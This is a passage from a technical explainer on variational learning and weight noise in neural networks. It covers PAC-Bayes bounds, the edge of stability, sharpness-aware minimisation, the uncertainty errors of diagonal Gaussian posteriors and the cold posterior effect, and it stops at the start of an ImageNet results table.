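Both expectations are over networks drawn from q. The prior p must not depend on the training data, and Ψ depends on the prior, λ and the number of examples, but not on q. Multiplying the right-hand side by λ gives the variational objective plus a constant, so minimising this objective also minimises the bound. Flat minima make the bound smaller because they allow wide noise, which has a low KL penalty, without raising the training loss much.

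For large networks, the bound can be too loose to guarantee anything. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound on it is only informative below 1. For losses between 0 and 1, Ψ is at most λ²/(8N), which adds 0.125 to the bound when λ = N = 50,000. Even with no training errors, the bound then stays below 1 only if the total KL penalty is below about 43,750. For the 272,000 weights of ResNet-20, that is an average of 0.16 per weight. With δ = 0.0002, a weight with curvature 0.001 has a KL penalty of 0.48 from its narrower noise alone. Unless most weights have almost no curvature, the bound is a reason to prefer flat minima but not a useful estimate of the test error.

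The bound also applies to a predictor that few people use, one that draws a new noisy network for every prediction. When the loss is NLL, the bound also covers the averaged prediction, but it doesn't cover the network at the mean weights. Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that a bound for the mean network needs one extra term:

(mean network's test loss − noisy test loss) − (mean network's training loss − noisy training loss)

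Suppose the noisy networks have an average loss of 0.30 on the training data and 0.35 on the test data, while the mean network has 0.20 and 0.31. Removing the noise lowers the training loss by 0.10 but the test loss by only 0.04, so the extra term is 0.06. If the loss were a convex function of the weights, the mean network's test loss could never exceed the noisy networks' average, but neural network losses aren't convex. For smooth losses, Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound the extra term using measures of flatness and factors that shrink as the training set grows. Their theorem assumes Gaussian noise of one fixed size for all weights, so it doesn't directly cover learned noise.

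### The edge of stability

Gradient descent limits curvature even without weight noise. On a parabola with curvature h and its minimum at zero, a step with learning rate α takes the weight from m to (1 − αh)m. The weight approaches zero only if h is below 2/α. With α = 0.1, this limit is 20. At h = 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so it overshoots zero but still converges to it. At h = 25, each step multiplies the weight by −1.5, so it diverges.

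The loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, and the highest curvature limits the step size. This curvature, the largest eigenvalue of H, is called the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that when gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, the sharpness tends to rise to about 2/α and hover there, while the loss keeps falling unevenly. They named this the edge of stability. On a parabola, gradient descent would diverge once the sharpness passed 2/α, but a network's curvature varies from place to place, and overshooting pushes the weights towards regions where it is lower.

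Ghosh and colleagues, four of whom also worked on IVON, analysed how weight noise changes the limit. Suppose each step averages the gradient over M noisy draws. In a direction with gradient g at the mean, their condition for the loss to fall on average amounts to

h + h³σ²/(M × g²) < 2/α

Without noise, this is the usual limit. With α = 0.1, g = 1, σ = 0.1 and one draw, the limit falls from 20 to 10. Doubling σ lowers it to about 7, while using four draws at the original σ raises it to nearly 14. The noise matters more in sharp directions because a given change in a weight alters the gradient more there. The limit also changes during training because it depends on the current gradient.

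To test this, Ghosh and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers), ResNet-20 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with a squared-error loss. In all three, adding weight noise to gradient descent led to lower sharpness and higher test accuracy. They found the same pattern on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). For the perceptron, they varied the noise at learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, where the ordinary sharpness limits are 40, 20 and 10. More noise and fewer draws both lowered the final sharpness, although some runs diverged. In the perceptron and ResNet-20, sharpness also closely followed the theory's predicted limit. They report sharpness and accuracy as training curves, not as a table of final accuracies, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

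The main experiments used the whole training set at every step and the same fixed noise level for every weight. Ordinary SGD uses small batches, which add their own randomness and may already provide some of the benefit. The results therefore support the mechanism but don't show that weight noise improves on ordinary SGD.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested learned noise by comparing IVON with Adam. Both optimisers give each weight its own step size, so the relevant quantity is curvature adjusted for those step sizes. With IVON, this adjusted curvature settled below 2/α, and narrower noise brought it closer to 2/α. They did not derive an exact limit for IVON, and they only conjecture how noise affects its gradient and curvature estimates.

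Varying the number of draws, M, helps to show whether flatter minima come only from smoothing the loss or also from the randomness of the gradient. The stability limit depends on M, but the penalty ½Σhσ² doesn't, because extra draws only estimate the same expected loss more accurately. If fewer draws give flatter minima, the randomness of the gradient must contribute something beyond the smoothing.

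Marusic, Wenger and colleagues (2026) tested this with learned noise in *Characterizing the Edge of Stability in Variational Training Without Priors*, leaving out the KL penalty. Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) had proved in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* that noise need not vanish without this penalty in linear models with more weights than training examples. With suitable settings, gradient descent on these models ends at the distribution closest to its starting point among those with the lowest training loss, so noise can survive in directions that the data do not constrain. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks.

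For a learning rate α, Marusic and colleagues predict that sharpness settles near

(2/α) × 1/(1 + 1/(Mγ))

where γ is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance of a gradient from one draw. With γ = 1, one draw halves the usual limit, and sixteen draws lower it by only 6%. They trained ResNet-34, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in batches of 128. Most layers started from pretrained weights, and only the input and output layers had noise. On CIFAR-10, as M rose from 1 to 16, sharpness increased and accuracy fell on both clean and corrupted test images. Sharpness followed the predicted curve, but Marusic and colleagues had fitted γ to the same measurements, which makes the agreement less impressive.

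With one draw, the network had lower sharpness than an ordinary one and did better on corrupted images, but only matched it on clean ones. The result on M conflicts with the advice of Shen and colleagues, who found that extra draws somewhat improved IVON. The difference may be because IVON also uses the draws to estimate curvature, so extra draws make its noise levels and step sizes more reliable.

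### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the average loss around the weights with the worst loss within a distance r. Finding the true worst case is too expensive, so each step uses an approximation:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights.
2. Move a distance r in the direction of that gradient, which raises the loss.
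3. Compute a second gradient there and apply it to the original weights.

SAM's extra gradient roughly doubles the computation needed for training. In *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise SAM for using a first-order approximation when flatness is a second-order property. Their variant limits how much the perturbation may raise the loss instead of how far it may move the weights. They report that it consistently outperforms SAM.

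*Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference* (2022) places SAM and variational learning in one family, whose members differ in whether the perturbation is Gaussian or worst-case and whether its size is fixed or learned. Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, prove a more precise connection. They replace the expected loss in the variational objective with the tightest upper bound that meets a convexity condition, and this bound contains a worst-case loss. For every radius r there is a noise level σ at which minimising the modified objective gives the same weights as SAM, provided that SAM's perturbation has length exactly r at the solution. They use this connection to build a version of SAM that also learns a variance for each weight. The theorem concerns the modified objective and not the expected loss itself, so it doesn't imply that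 random noise works as well as SAM.

Worst-case and random perturbations differ greatly in how strongly they penalise sharp directions. Near a minimum, the worst perturbation of length r raises the loss by ½r² times the largest curvature, while a random one of the same length raises it by ½r² times the average curvature. If one of a million directions has curvature 100 and the rest have curvature 0.001, the average is 0.0011, so a random perturbation would have to be about 300 times as long as the worst one to raise the loss by the same amount.

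### Random noise compared with SAM

In practice, random noise has usually done worse than the worst-case perturbation used in SAM. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, write that its performance "always lags behind". They found that random noise has to be much larger than SAM's perturbations, which makes it hard for training to converge. To address this, they train on a mixture of the noisy loss and the ordinary loss. The two gradients can be computed in parallel, and Li and colleagues report results comparable to SAM's or better.

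Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, compared the methods by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. The figures below are averages over three runs and the last 50 of 250 epochs:

| Method | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.0002 | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| SAM with a random direction | 0.0002 | 99.0% | 76.5% |
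| SGD | 0.0002 | 99.0% | 76.7% |
| SGD | 0 | 100.0% | 78.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.0625 | 0 | 98.5% | 79.5% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.075 | 0 | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.0875 | 0 | 89.8% | 79.6% |

A random perturbation of the same length as SAM's had no benefit. Much larger noise improved on SGD by 2.0 points at the best setting and came close to SAM, though the comparison with SAM is inexact because the weight decay differed. The networks trained with noise fitted the training data less well, whereas those trained with SAM fitted it almost perfectly, so the two methods seem to reach similar accuracy in different ways. Han and colleagues also penalised curvature directly, through either the trace or the largest eigenvalue. Both penalties usually improved on SGD but remained well below SAM. This is evidence against the idea that flatness fully explains SAM's success, although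 the penalties covered only the network's final layer.

A network can also become much more tolerant of weight noise without becoming more accurate. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, studied networks for analogue chips, whose hardware errors act like noise on the weights. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of noise, scaled to the largest weight in each filter, and tested it with and without noise:

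| Training noise | No test noise | Test noise 0.05 | Test noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 0.02 | 78.9% | 67.1% | 50.1% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

Training with the most noise raised accuracy by about 14 points under strong test noise but lowered it by 2.3 points without test noise. The trained networks were in regions where accuracy holds up under large perturbations, but their mean weights were not more accurate as a result. SAM did better than random noise when the test noise was small but worked poorly when it was large. Jacobson and colleagues attribute SAM's poor performance there to gradients that nearly vanish at strongly perturbed weights, a problem that also affects random noise to a lesser degree. Gradually increasing the perturbation during training helped both methods.

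Ghosh and colleagues and Han and colleagues both found gains from fixed noise in training that lacked some common source of regularisation. Ghosh and colleagues did not use small batches in their main comparisons, and Han and colleagues used no data augmentation and, in the noisy runs, no weight decay. Noise may help most where little else prevents overfitting, though no experiment covered here varies these factors systematically.

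### Rescaling the weights

Another, more basic objection to flatness as an explanation is that the curvature can change greatly while the network's predictions stay the same. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 can have this effect.

Neither the sum of the loss's curvatures at a minimum nor the largest of them can determine how well a network generalises, because networks that compute the same function can have different curvatures. For example, a network with one unit and two positive weights, a and b, that should output 1 for an input of 1 has the loss ½(ab − 1)². At any minimum, the curvature is b² for weight a and a² for weight b. The two curvatures sum to 2 when a = b = 1 and to 100.01 when a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the network computes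 the same function and has the same test accuracy in both cases.

This is a stronger objection to flatness as a measurement than to noise as a training method, because training with fixed noise favours the balanced version of the network, where a and b are equal. Weight decay also favours this version. However, the noise may then reduce curvature partly by rebalancing the weights, which doesn't improve test accuracy.

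Learned noise adapts to the rescaling. When a is ten times as large, its curvature falls by a factor of 100, so its best σ is about ten times as large. With δ = 0.0002, the logarithmic penalty is 8.52 for the balanced network and 8.53 for the unbalanced one, whereas the penalty from fixed noise rises fiftyfold. The effects of rescaling on the two weights' logarithmic penalties nearly cancel only because the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight. If a unit has different numbers of incoming and outgoing weights, rescaling changes the logarithmic penalty as well.

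Another reply is to make the perturbation proportional to the weights. Kwon and colleagues (2021) did this for worst-case perturbations in adaptive SAM, which scales the neighbourhood around each weight by the weight's size. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, used random noise instead, multiplying each weight by a Gaussian number with mean one. Rescaling a unit then rescales the noise too, so the noisy networks still compute the same functions. Multiplicative noise also imitates input corruption, since changing an input from x to x + e has the same effect on a unit as multiplying the weight on that input by 1 + e/x.

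Trinh and colleagues tested their method on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. It improved accuracy on corrupted images without lowering it on clean ones, and training took about as much compute as with SGD. Jacobson and colleagues also used noise that grows with the weights, but it lowered clean accuracy in their experiments. Making the noise grow with the weights therefore answers the objection about rescaling but doesn't guarantee better accuracy on clean data. Normalisation layers also make a network's output insensitive to the size of some weights, which changes how noise on those weights affects the network.

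## Why independent Gaussian noise can misstate uncertainty

A diagonal Gaussian ignores correlations between weights, but the data often determine combinations of weights much better than individual weights. Networks sampled from it can therefore disagree too much on inputs similar to the training data and too little on unfamiliar ones. Researchers have proved this for simple models, but it is less clear how far it applies to large networks trained with IVON.

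### A linear model with an exact answer

In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian measurement noise, the exact posterior is also Gaussian and has a simple formula, so approximations can be checked against it. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, compared this posterior with the diagonal Gaussian that minimises the variational objective. The two have the same mean, so the approximation's mean prediction is correct and only its predictive variance, which measures how much the output varies between sampled sets of weights, can be wrong.

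Suppose a model has two weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and the two inputs are equal in every training example. The data then determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. Precision is one divided by variance, so the prior has precision 1 in every direction. If the data add a precision of 100 along the direction (1, 1), the exact variance there is 1/101. Along (1, −1), it remains 1. (These figures are for test inputs of length one.)

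The exact posterior combines a well-known sum with an unknown difference by making the weights negatively correlated: if one is higher, the other is lower. Independent noise cannot do this. The best variance for each weight follows the earlier formula σ² = 1/(λh + 1/s²), where the added precision λh is 50 for each weight. The diagonal Gaussian therefore has a variance of 1/51 in every direction. With P weights and the same total of 100, the variance is 1/(1 + 100/P), which is about 0.91 for 1,000 weights:

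| Weights | Direction of the test input | Exact variance | Diagonal variance | Diagonal ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Like the training data | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 1.98 |
| 2 | Orthogonal to the training data | 1 | 0.0196 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | Like the training data | 0.0099 | 0.909 | 91.8 |
| 1,000 | Orthogonal to the training data | 1 | 0.909 | 0.91 |

With two weights, the diagonal Gaussian is somewhat underconfident on familiar inputs and extremely overconfident on unfamiliar ones. With 1,000 weights, its uncertainty is nearly right on unfamiliar inputs, but its predictions on familiar inputs are almost as uncertain as under the prior. This is because the data provide only a thousandth of the information about each weight, so each weight's variance hardly falls, and the independent noise on all the weights adds up in the prediction. In the exact posterior, the correlation between any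 two of the 1,000 weights is only about −0.001, but there are almost 500,000 pairs, and their combined effect is large. Small correlations between individual weights therefore don't show that it is safe to ignore them.

Odgers and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for linear regression in general, provided that all weights have the same prior variance and the model is correct. For both the exact posterior and the best diagonal Gaussian, the average predictive variance over the N training inputs is

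(noise variance/N) × (P − prior precision × sum of the weight variances)

The diagonal Gaussian gives each weight the variance it would have if all the others were fixed, so its sum of weight variances is never larger than the exact sum. In the example with two weights, it gives each weight a variance of 0.0196, whereas the exact variance is 0.505. A smaller sum means that less is subtracted from P, so understating the uncertainty about the weights makes the average predictive variance too large. This result holds for the average over the training inputs, so individual inputs can be exceptions. For inputs pointing in random directions, the diagonal Gaussian is overconfident on average, as the usual description of it suggests.

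The ratios in the last column of the table average exactly one over all the directions, so a slight understatement in many directions has to be balanced by a large overstatement in a few. With 1,000 weights, the ratio is 0.91 in 999 directions and 91.8 in the remaining one.

Odgers and colleagues also state that, when the data lie along a single direction, the diagonal variance returns to the prior variance as the number of weights grows without limit. Their proof holds the total information fixed, as in the table, but the inputs they describe get longer as weights are added, so the total information grows. In the example, each weight would then keep a precision of 50 from the data, and the diagonal variance would stay at 1/51 instead of returning to the prior. With 1,000 weights, the exact variance would be 1/50,001, so the diagonal Gaussian would overstate it by a factor of about 980. The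 limiting result therefore holds only if the inputs are scaled so that adding weights does not add information.

### Why one temperature does not suit every input

A temperature T below 1 reduces excessive noise. In this linear model, it multiplies every variance by T without moving the mean. IVON users can do the same by changing λ, since σ² = 1/(λ(h + δ)). With the weight decay δ fixed, multiplying λ by ten gives the same noise as a temperature of 0.1.

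No single temperature corrects both errors in the example. With two weights, the correct T is 0.50 for familiar inputs and 51 for orthogonal ones. With 1,000 weights, the values are 0.011 and 1.1. Setting T to 0.011 then corrects the predictions on familiar inputs but lowers the variance on orthogonal ones to 0.0099, a hundred times too small. The diagonal Gaussian here has the same variance in every direction, so rescaling it cannot make the model less confident about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones.

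Odgers and colleagues simulated this case 10,000 times with 2 and with 1,024 weights. On familiar inputs, lowering the temperature improved the test NLL until the predictions matched those of the exact posterior, and lowering it further made the NLL worse. With 1,024 weights, averaging predictions over the noise at T = 1 was far worse than using the mean weights without noise. Too low a temperature did much less damage than too high a one. On orthogonal inputs, the best temperature was above one with 2 weights and about one with 1,024.

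They then used real datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use to compare regression methods. Their model was a weighted sum of 500 fixed bell-shaped functions of the inputs. It could represent curved relationships but was still linear in its weights, so they could compute the exact posterior. They split each dataset 15 ways into training data, similar test data and unfamiliar test data. To get the unfamiliar data, they sorted the examples by one input and set aside a range of its values. They looked for the temperature that brought the diagonal predictions closest to the exact ones.

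On the training data and similar test data, the temperature that brought predictions closest to those of the exact posterior was below one for every dataset and every measure of closeness. Unfamiliar test data always required a higher temperature than similar test data, often above one. This is good evidence that the problem occurs with realistic inputs. It does not show that cooling improves predictions of real outcomes, because the exact posterior comes from the same model and may itself be wrong.

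The evidence from neural networks in the same paper is much weaker. Odgers and colleagues used IVON to train two networks on a one-dimensional sine-shaped dataset, one with 16 units per layer and the other with 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the wider network had much wider uncertainty bands where there was training data. The linear theory predicts this, but there was no exact posterior to show which network's bands were closer to correct. The paper also doesn't report the IVON settings for these runs. The starting curvature h₀ can largely determine IVON's final noise, and the same noise per weight can affect a wider network's output more. The wider bands could therefore come from the settings, from a flaw in the diagonal Gaussian, or from both.

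### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

Earlier work found the opposite error, overconfidence, in the gaps between groups of training examples. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 units on two clusters of points. With a diagonal Gaussian, the network was about as confident between the clusters as within them. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow sampling method that can come close to the exact posterior, gave much more uncertainty in the gap. So did a linearised Laplace approximation, which fits a correlated Gaussian around the weights of an ordinarily trained network.

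The researchers attribute the failure to the lack of correlations between weights. For a network to be uncertain in the gap but certain at the clusters, several weights must vary together so that their effects cancel at the training points. With independent noise, the weights don't vary together, so any noise that makes the network uncertain in the gap also spoils its fit to the data.

Standard benchmarks had not revealed this problem because their test examples are scattered among the training examples. Foong, Li and colleagues sorted each UCI dataset by one input at a time and held out the middle third for testing. On two of the datasets, energy and naval, the diagonal Gaussian did about as badly as an ordinary network with weight decay, and both were far worse than the linearised Laplace approximation. On the usual random splits, the diagonal Gaussian had been one of the two best methods.

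*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) shows that misstated uncertainty can be unavoidable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Its theorem concerns two inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a third input on the same line that is closer to the origin than either. Under any diagonal Gaussian, the predictive variance at the third input is at most the sum of the variances at the other two. If the variance is 0.01 at an input in each of two data clusters, it cannot exceed 0.02 at such a point between them. Better training or a different prior cannot remove this limit. The theorem covers only certain lines through the input space, but the researchers found similar behaviour along randomly chosen ones.

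The limit disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide network with two hidden layers and a diagonal Gaussian can approximate any continuous pattern of means and variances on a bounded region as closely as desired. But training did not find suitable distributions. In networks with up to four hidden layers, the diagonal Gaussian's predictive standard deviation was often about ten times too small between clusters of data and somewhat too large at the clusters, which matches the pattern in linear regression. When the researchers started training from a solution with the right uncertainty between clusters, optimising the variational objective removed that uncertainty, so poor optimisation is not the only cause.

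These errors can have practical costs. Foong and colleagues tested active learning, in which a model repeatedly requests a label for the example it is most uncertain about. They used the naval dataset, with 11,934 examples and 14 inputs, starting with five labels and adding fifty. For comparison, they used exact inference in an infinitely wide network. The table shows the typical test error (root mean squared error), on a scale where always predicting the average scores about 1:

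| Hidden layers | Exact, chosen examples | Exact, random examples | Diagonal, chosen examples | Diagonal, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With exact inference, choosing examples by uncertainty cut the error by about two-thirds. With the diagonal Gaussian, it made the error much larger in the shallowest network and had almost no effect in the deepest. In the network with one hidden layer, selection by uncertainty chose no examples from many clusters, including all those nearest the centre of the data.

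Farquhar, Smith and Gal defend the diagonal Gaussian in *Liberty or Depth* (2020). In their experiments with 100 units per layer, deeper networks became more uncertain between clusters, though not necessarily as much as with HMC. They regard the theorem about two hidden layers as a promising sign for deep networks. Foong and colleagues reply that the two groups used different priors and measured different things, since Farquhar and colleagues also relied on classification accuracy. A network can classify images well without having the right uncertainty in every gap, so both sets of results can be correct.

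### Pruned units and very wide networks

The penalty in the variational objective can also make a network simpler than the data justify. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained a network with 50 hidden units on a small dataset of Boston house prices. After training, 39 of the units had outgoing weights fixed near zero, and all their incoming weights had returned to the prior, so only 11 units still affected the prediction.

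Switching off a unit in this way can greatly reduce the KL penalty. Suppose a unit has 13 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, all with means near zero and standard deviations of 0.1, and the prior is a standard normal. The total penalty is about 25. If the outgoing weight instead has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, the incoming weights no longer matter and can return to the prior, where their penalty is zero. The total falls to about 4, so training keeps the unit active only if it improves the fit by more than the difference of about 21.

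Trippe and Turner found pruning even when they generated the data from a network of the same kind and started training at that network's weights. More data reduced the pruning. On the house prices, the NLL of the averaged prediction eventually rose on both the training and test data while the variational objective was still improving, a sign of underfitting. Graves considered the ability to delete weights an advantage because it makes networks smaller. Trippe and Turner see it as a weakness because, when there is little data, most weights should be uncertain rather than confidently estimated as zero.

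They also compared learned noise with fixed noise of one tuned size for the weights and another for the biases, and with a Gaussian that allowed correlations within each layer. The table gives test NLL on six UCI datasets:

| Dataset | Fixed noise | Learned diagonal noise | Learned noise with correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 2.54 | 2.62 | 2.89 |
| Concrete | 3.07 | 3.00 | 3.24 |
| Energy | 0.58 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
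| Power | 2.78 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| Wine | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Yacht | 0.70 | 1.00 | 2.26 |

Fixed noise did better than learned diagonal noise on four of the six datasets, but the difference was large compared with the standard errors only on the yacht data. The correlated Gaussian did worst on all six, even though it can represent any diagonal Gaussian, so a more flexible posterior does not always perform better. Trippe and Turner could not use the local reparameterisation trick with the correlated Gaussian, and they suggest that the resulting noisier gradients may have contributed to its poor performance.

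In very wide networks, the penalty can suppress almost everything the network should learn. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) prove in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that as width grows without limit, the predictions of the best diagonal Gaussian return to those of the prior. The theorem assumes a fixed dataset, a fully connected network, Gaussian measurement noise and an odd activation function such as tanh, where flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. It also assumes that each layer's output is scaled down as the width grows, which keeps the prior predictions within a sensible range.

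The proof begins with a limit on the KL penalty. The best posterior must have an objective at least as good as the prior's, and there is a limit to how much it can improve the fit, so its total penalty has a ceiling that does not depend on width. For one hidden layer of M units and a single input x, the average prediction can then differ from the prior's by at most

⅔ × √((1 + x²)/M) × KL

With x = 1 and a penalty of 10, the limit is 0.94 for 100 units and 0.094 for 10,000. Fitting the data requires many small changes to the weights, and the penalty does not allow enough of them.

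Coker and colleagues say that their bounds are too loose to apply to networks of normal size. For one hidden layer, their sufficient condition requires the width to be much larger than the square of the number of examples, which is 2.5 billion for the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10. But the effect can appear at much smaller widths. In a test with two training points, at +1 and −1, networks with more than 1,000 units had average predictions within about 0.01 of zero, the prior's average.

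The theorem doesn't extend to ReLU networks. Coker and colleagues construct a dataset that does affect the predictions of the best diagonal Gaussian for these networks. On the other datasets they tried, wider ReLU networks still tended to fit less well, but it was unclear whether their predictions were returning to the prior. The theorem is a reason for caution about the large convolutional networks and language models that IVON trains, but it doesn't prove that a diagonal Gaussian fails for them.

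### The cold posterior effect

Diagonal Gaussians don't seem to be the only source of excess noise, because more accurate posteriors often need cooling too. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) used a sampling method that doesn't assume independent weights, with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a text network on IMDB film reviews. At T = 1, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single network trained with SGD. Cooling improved both accuracy and NLL. On CIFAR-10, the improvement was clear below T = 0.1, and even T = 0.0001 gave better results than SGD. On the film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly 0.01 to 0.2.

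Wenzel and colleagues named this the cold posterior effect. It is a problem for the Bayesian argument because using a temperature of 0.1 amounts to counting each training example ten times. They also found that earlier variational studies had often reduced the weight of the KL penalty, sometimes to between 0.00001 and 0.001 of its proper value. Osawa and colleagues had in effect reduced it too, by multiplying the effective sample size by five or ten. Researchers have proposed four main explanations for the effect.

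- **Data augmentation.** Training on cropped and mirrored photographs changes the loss in a way that the usual Bayesian model does not describe. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with HMC in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). The effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. At T = 1, their text network also did better than both SGD and an ensemble of 50 networks.
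- **The likelihood.** The people who build image datasets often discard ambiguous pictures, so the remaining labels are more reliable than the model assumes. A colder posterior gives such labels more weight. According to Pitas and Arbel's *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), this curation explains only part of the effect.
- **The prior.** A Gaussian prior on every weight may favour unsuitable functions. The thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) cites studies in which a different prior reduced the effect and another in which the effect remained.
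- **The approximation.** Odgers and colleagues found that cooling helped in simulations with a correct prior, a correct likelihood and no augmentation. The diagonal Gaussian can therefore produce the effect on its own.

These explanations are compatible. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci and colleagues reproduced the effect with each of the three factors in the title on its own. Odgers and colleagues' explanation applies to variational methods but cannot account for the original finding, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use a diagonal Gaussian. According to the 2024 thesis, the effect always indicates underfitting, whatever the cause. That fits the linear example, where too much noise hides what the model has learned about familiar inputs.

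Lowering the temperature can correct the model if the likelihood gives the labels too little weight. But if the problem is that the noise leaves out correlations between weights, lowering the temperature improves predictions on familiar inputs and worsens overconfidence on unfamiliar ones.

### IVON as a counterexample

Shen and colleagues cite Trippe and Turner, Foong and colleagues, and Coker and colleagues as sources of doubt about variational learning, and present IVON as evidence against that doubt. They report good accuracy and calibration at λ = N, nominally a temperature of one. They also show an example in which IVON's uncertainty increases between clusters of data. This shows that a diagonal Gaussian can avoid the failure, but a single plot doesn't show how often it does.

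The results at λ = N are also weaker evidence for the variational posterior than they seem, because the remainder of h₀ keeps IVON's noise below the level that minimises its objective. In the CIFAR-10 runs, this remainder made the variance of a weight with no measured curvature about 340 times too small, which is the reduction a temperature of 0.003 would produce. Choosing h₀ for good results can therefore have much the same effect as choosing a temperature. IVON's performance shows that the algorithm works with well-chosen settings, but it doesn't show that the exact minimum of the variational objective would work as well.

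Consistent with this interpretation, Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) report in *VIKING* that IVON tends to learn nearly identical variances for all weights, for example in a network trained on CIFAR-10. They take this as a sign that the posterior is inaccurate. The similar variances could also come from what remains of h₀, which caps the noise at the same level for all weights with little curvature.

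Shen and colleagues report more direct evidence from a 2021 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where an earlier version of IVON won both tracks. The organisers scored entries by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior computed on hundreds of specialised processors. However, the winning entry combined several independently trained Gaussians, and such a mixture can represent disagreements that a single diagonal Gaussian cannot.

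Another possible defence is that correlations between weights matter less in large networks. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026) sampled posteriors in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* and found that, with many redundant units, the distributions of individual weights approach the prior and the correlations between them shrink. A weight distribution close to the prior is therefore not by itself a sign of failure.

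The simplest example in that paper also shows why small correlations can be essential. A linear network with M hidden units multiplies its input by a sum of M terms, where each term is the product of one unit's incoming and outgoing weights. If the data fix this sum at 2, the two weights in each pair have a covariance of 2/M in the exact posterior, which is tiny when M is large. Every weight has a mean of zero, so these covariances account for the entire sum. Independent weights with the same means and variances would give an average sum of zero. A diagonal Gaussian can avoid this by moving the means away from zero, but then it no longer matches the exact posterior distribution of each weight.

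### Posteriors with correlations

VIKING, the method of Fadel and colleagues, includes correlations without storing one for every pair of weights. It uses one variance for changes to the weights that affect the loss on training examples and another for changes that do not. To draw a network, the program:

1. draws independent noise for all the weights;
2. finds the part of this noise that, to a first approximation, leaves the loss on every training example unchanged;
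3. multiplies this part by one learned standard deviation and the rest by another;
4. adds both parts to the mean weights.

In the linear example, this family contains the exact posterior. The variance is 1/101 along the direction of the data and 1 in every other direction, whether there are 2 weights or 1,000. Large networks also have many directions that the data do not constrain. ResNet-20 has 272,000 weights, and the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 can constrain at most 50,000 directions in this sense, which leaves at least 222,000 unconstrained.

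Step 2 takes a lot of computation because it solves a large system of equations involving the gradient of every training example. VIKING avoids storing the full system and updates the solution one batch at a time, but it still needs much more computation than drawing independent noise. Fadel and colleagues report that VIKING gets better results than a wide range of other methods. Odgers and colleagues suggest that correlated posteriors like VIKING's may succeed because they avoid the diagonal Gaussian's excess variance on familiar inputs. But the comparison with IVON does not isolate that cause, because VIKING also learns only two variances and trains them with a different algorithm.

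## Image classification experiments

The researchers who developed VOGN and IVON ran the largest tests of them, using standard collections of labelled photographs. In 2019, VOGN roughly matched the accuracy of ordinary optimisers on ImageNet and gave better calibrated probabilities. In 2024, IVON beat SGD and AdamW in nearly every comparison. A 2025 rerun by another group did not reproduce IVON's lead in accuracy on the two larger datasets it used.

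### VOGN in 2019

Osawa and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, on ImageNet for 90 epochs. They divided each batch of 4,096 photographs among 128 processors. For VOGN, each processor drew its own noisy weights, so each step averaged gradients over 128 draws. At test time, VOGN averaged predictions over ten draws. They also tested OGN, which scales its steps by curvature as VOGN does but computes its gradients at the mean weights, without noise.

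| Method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | NLL | ECE |
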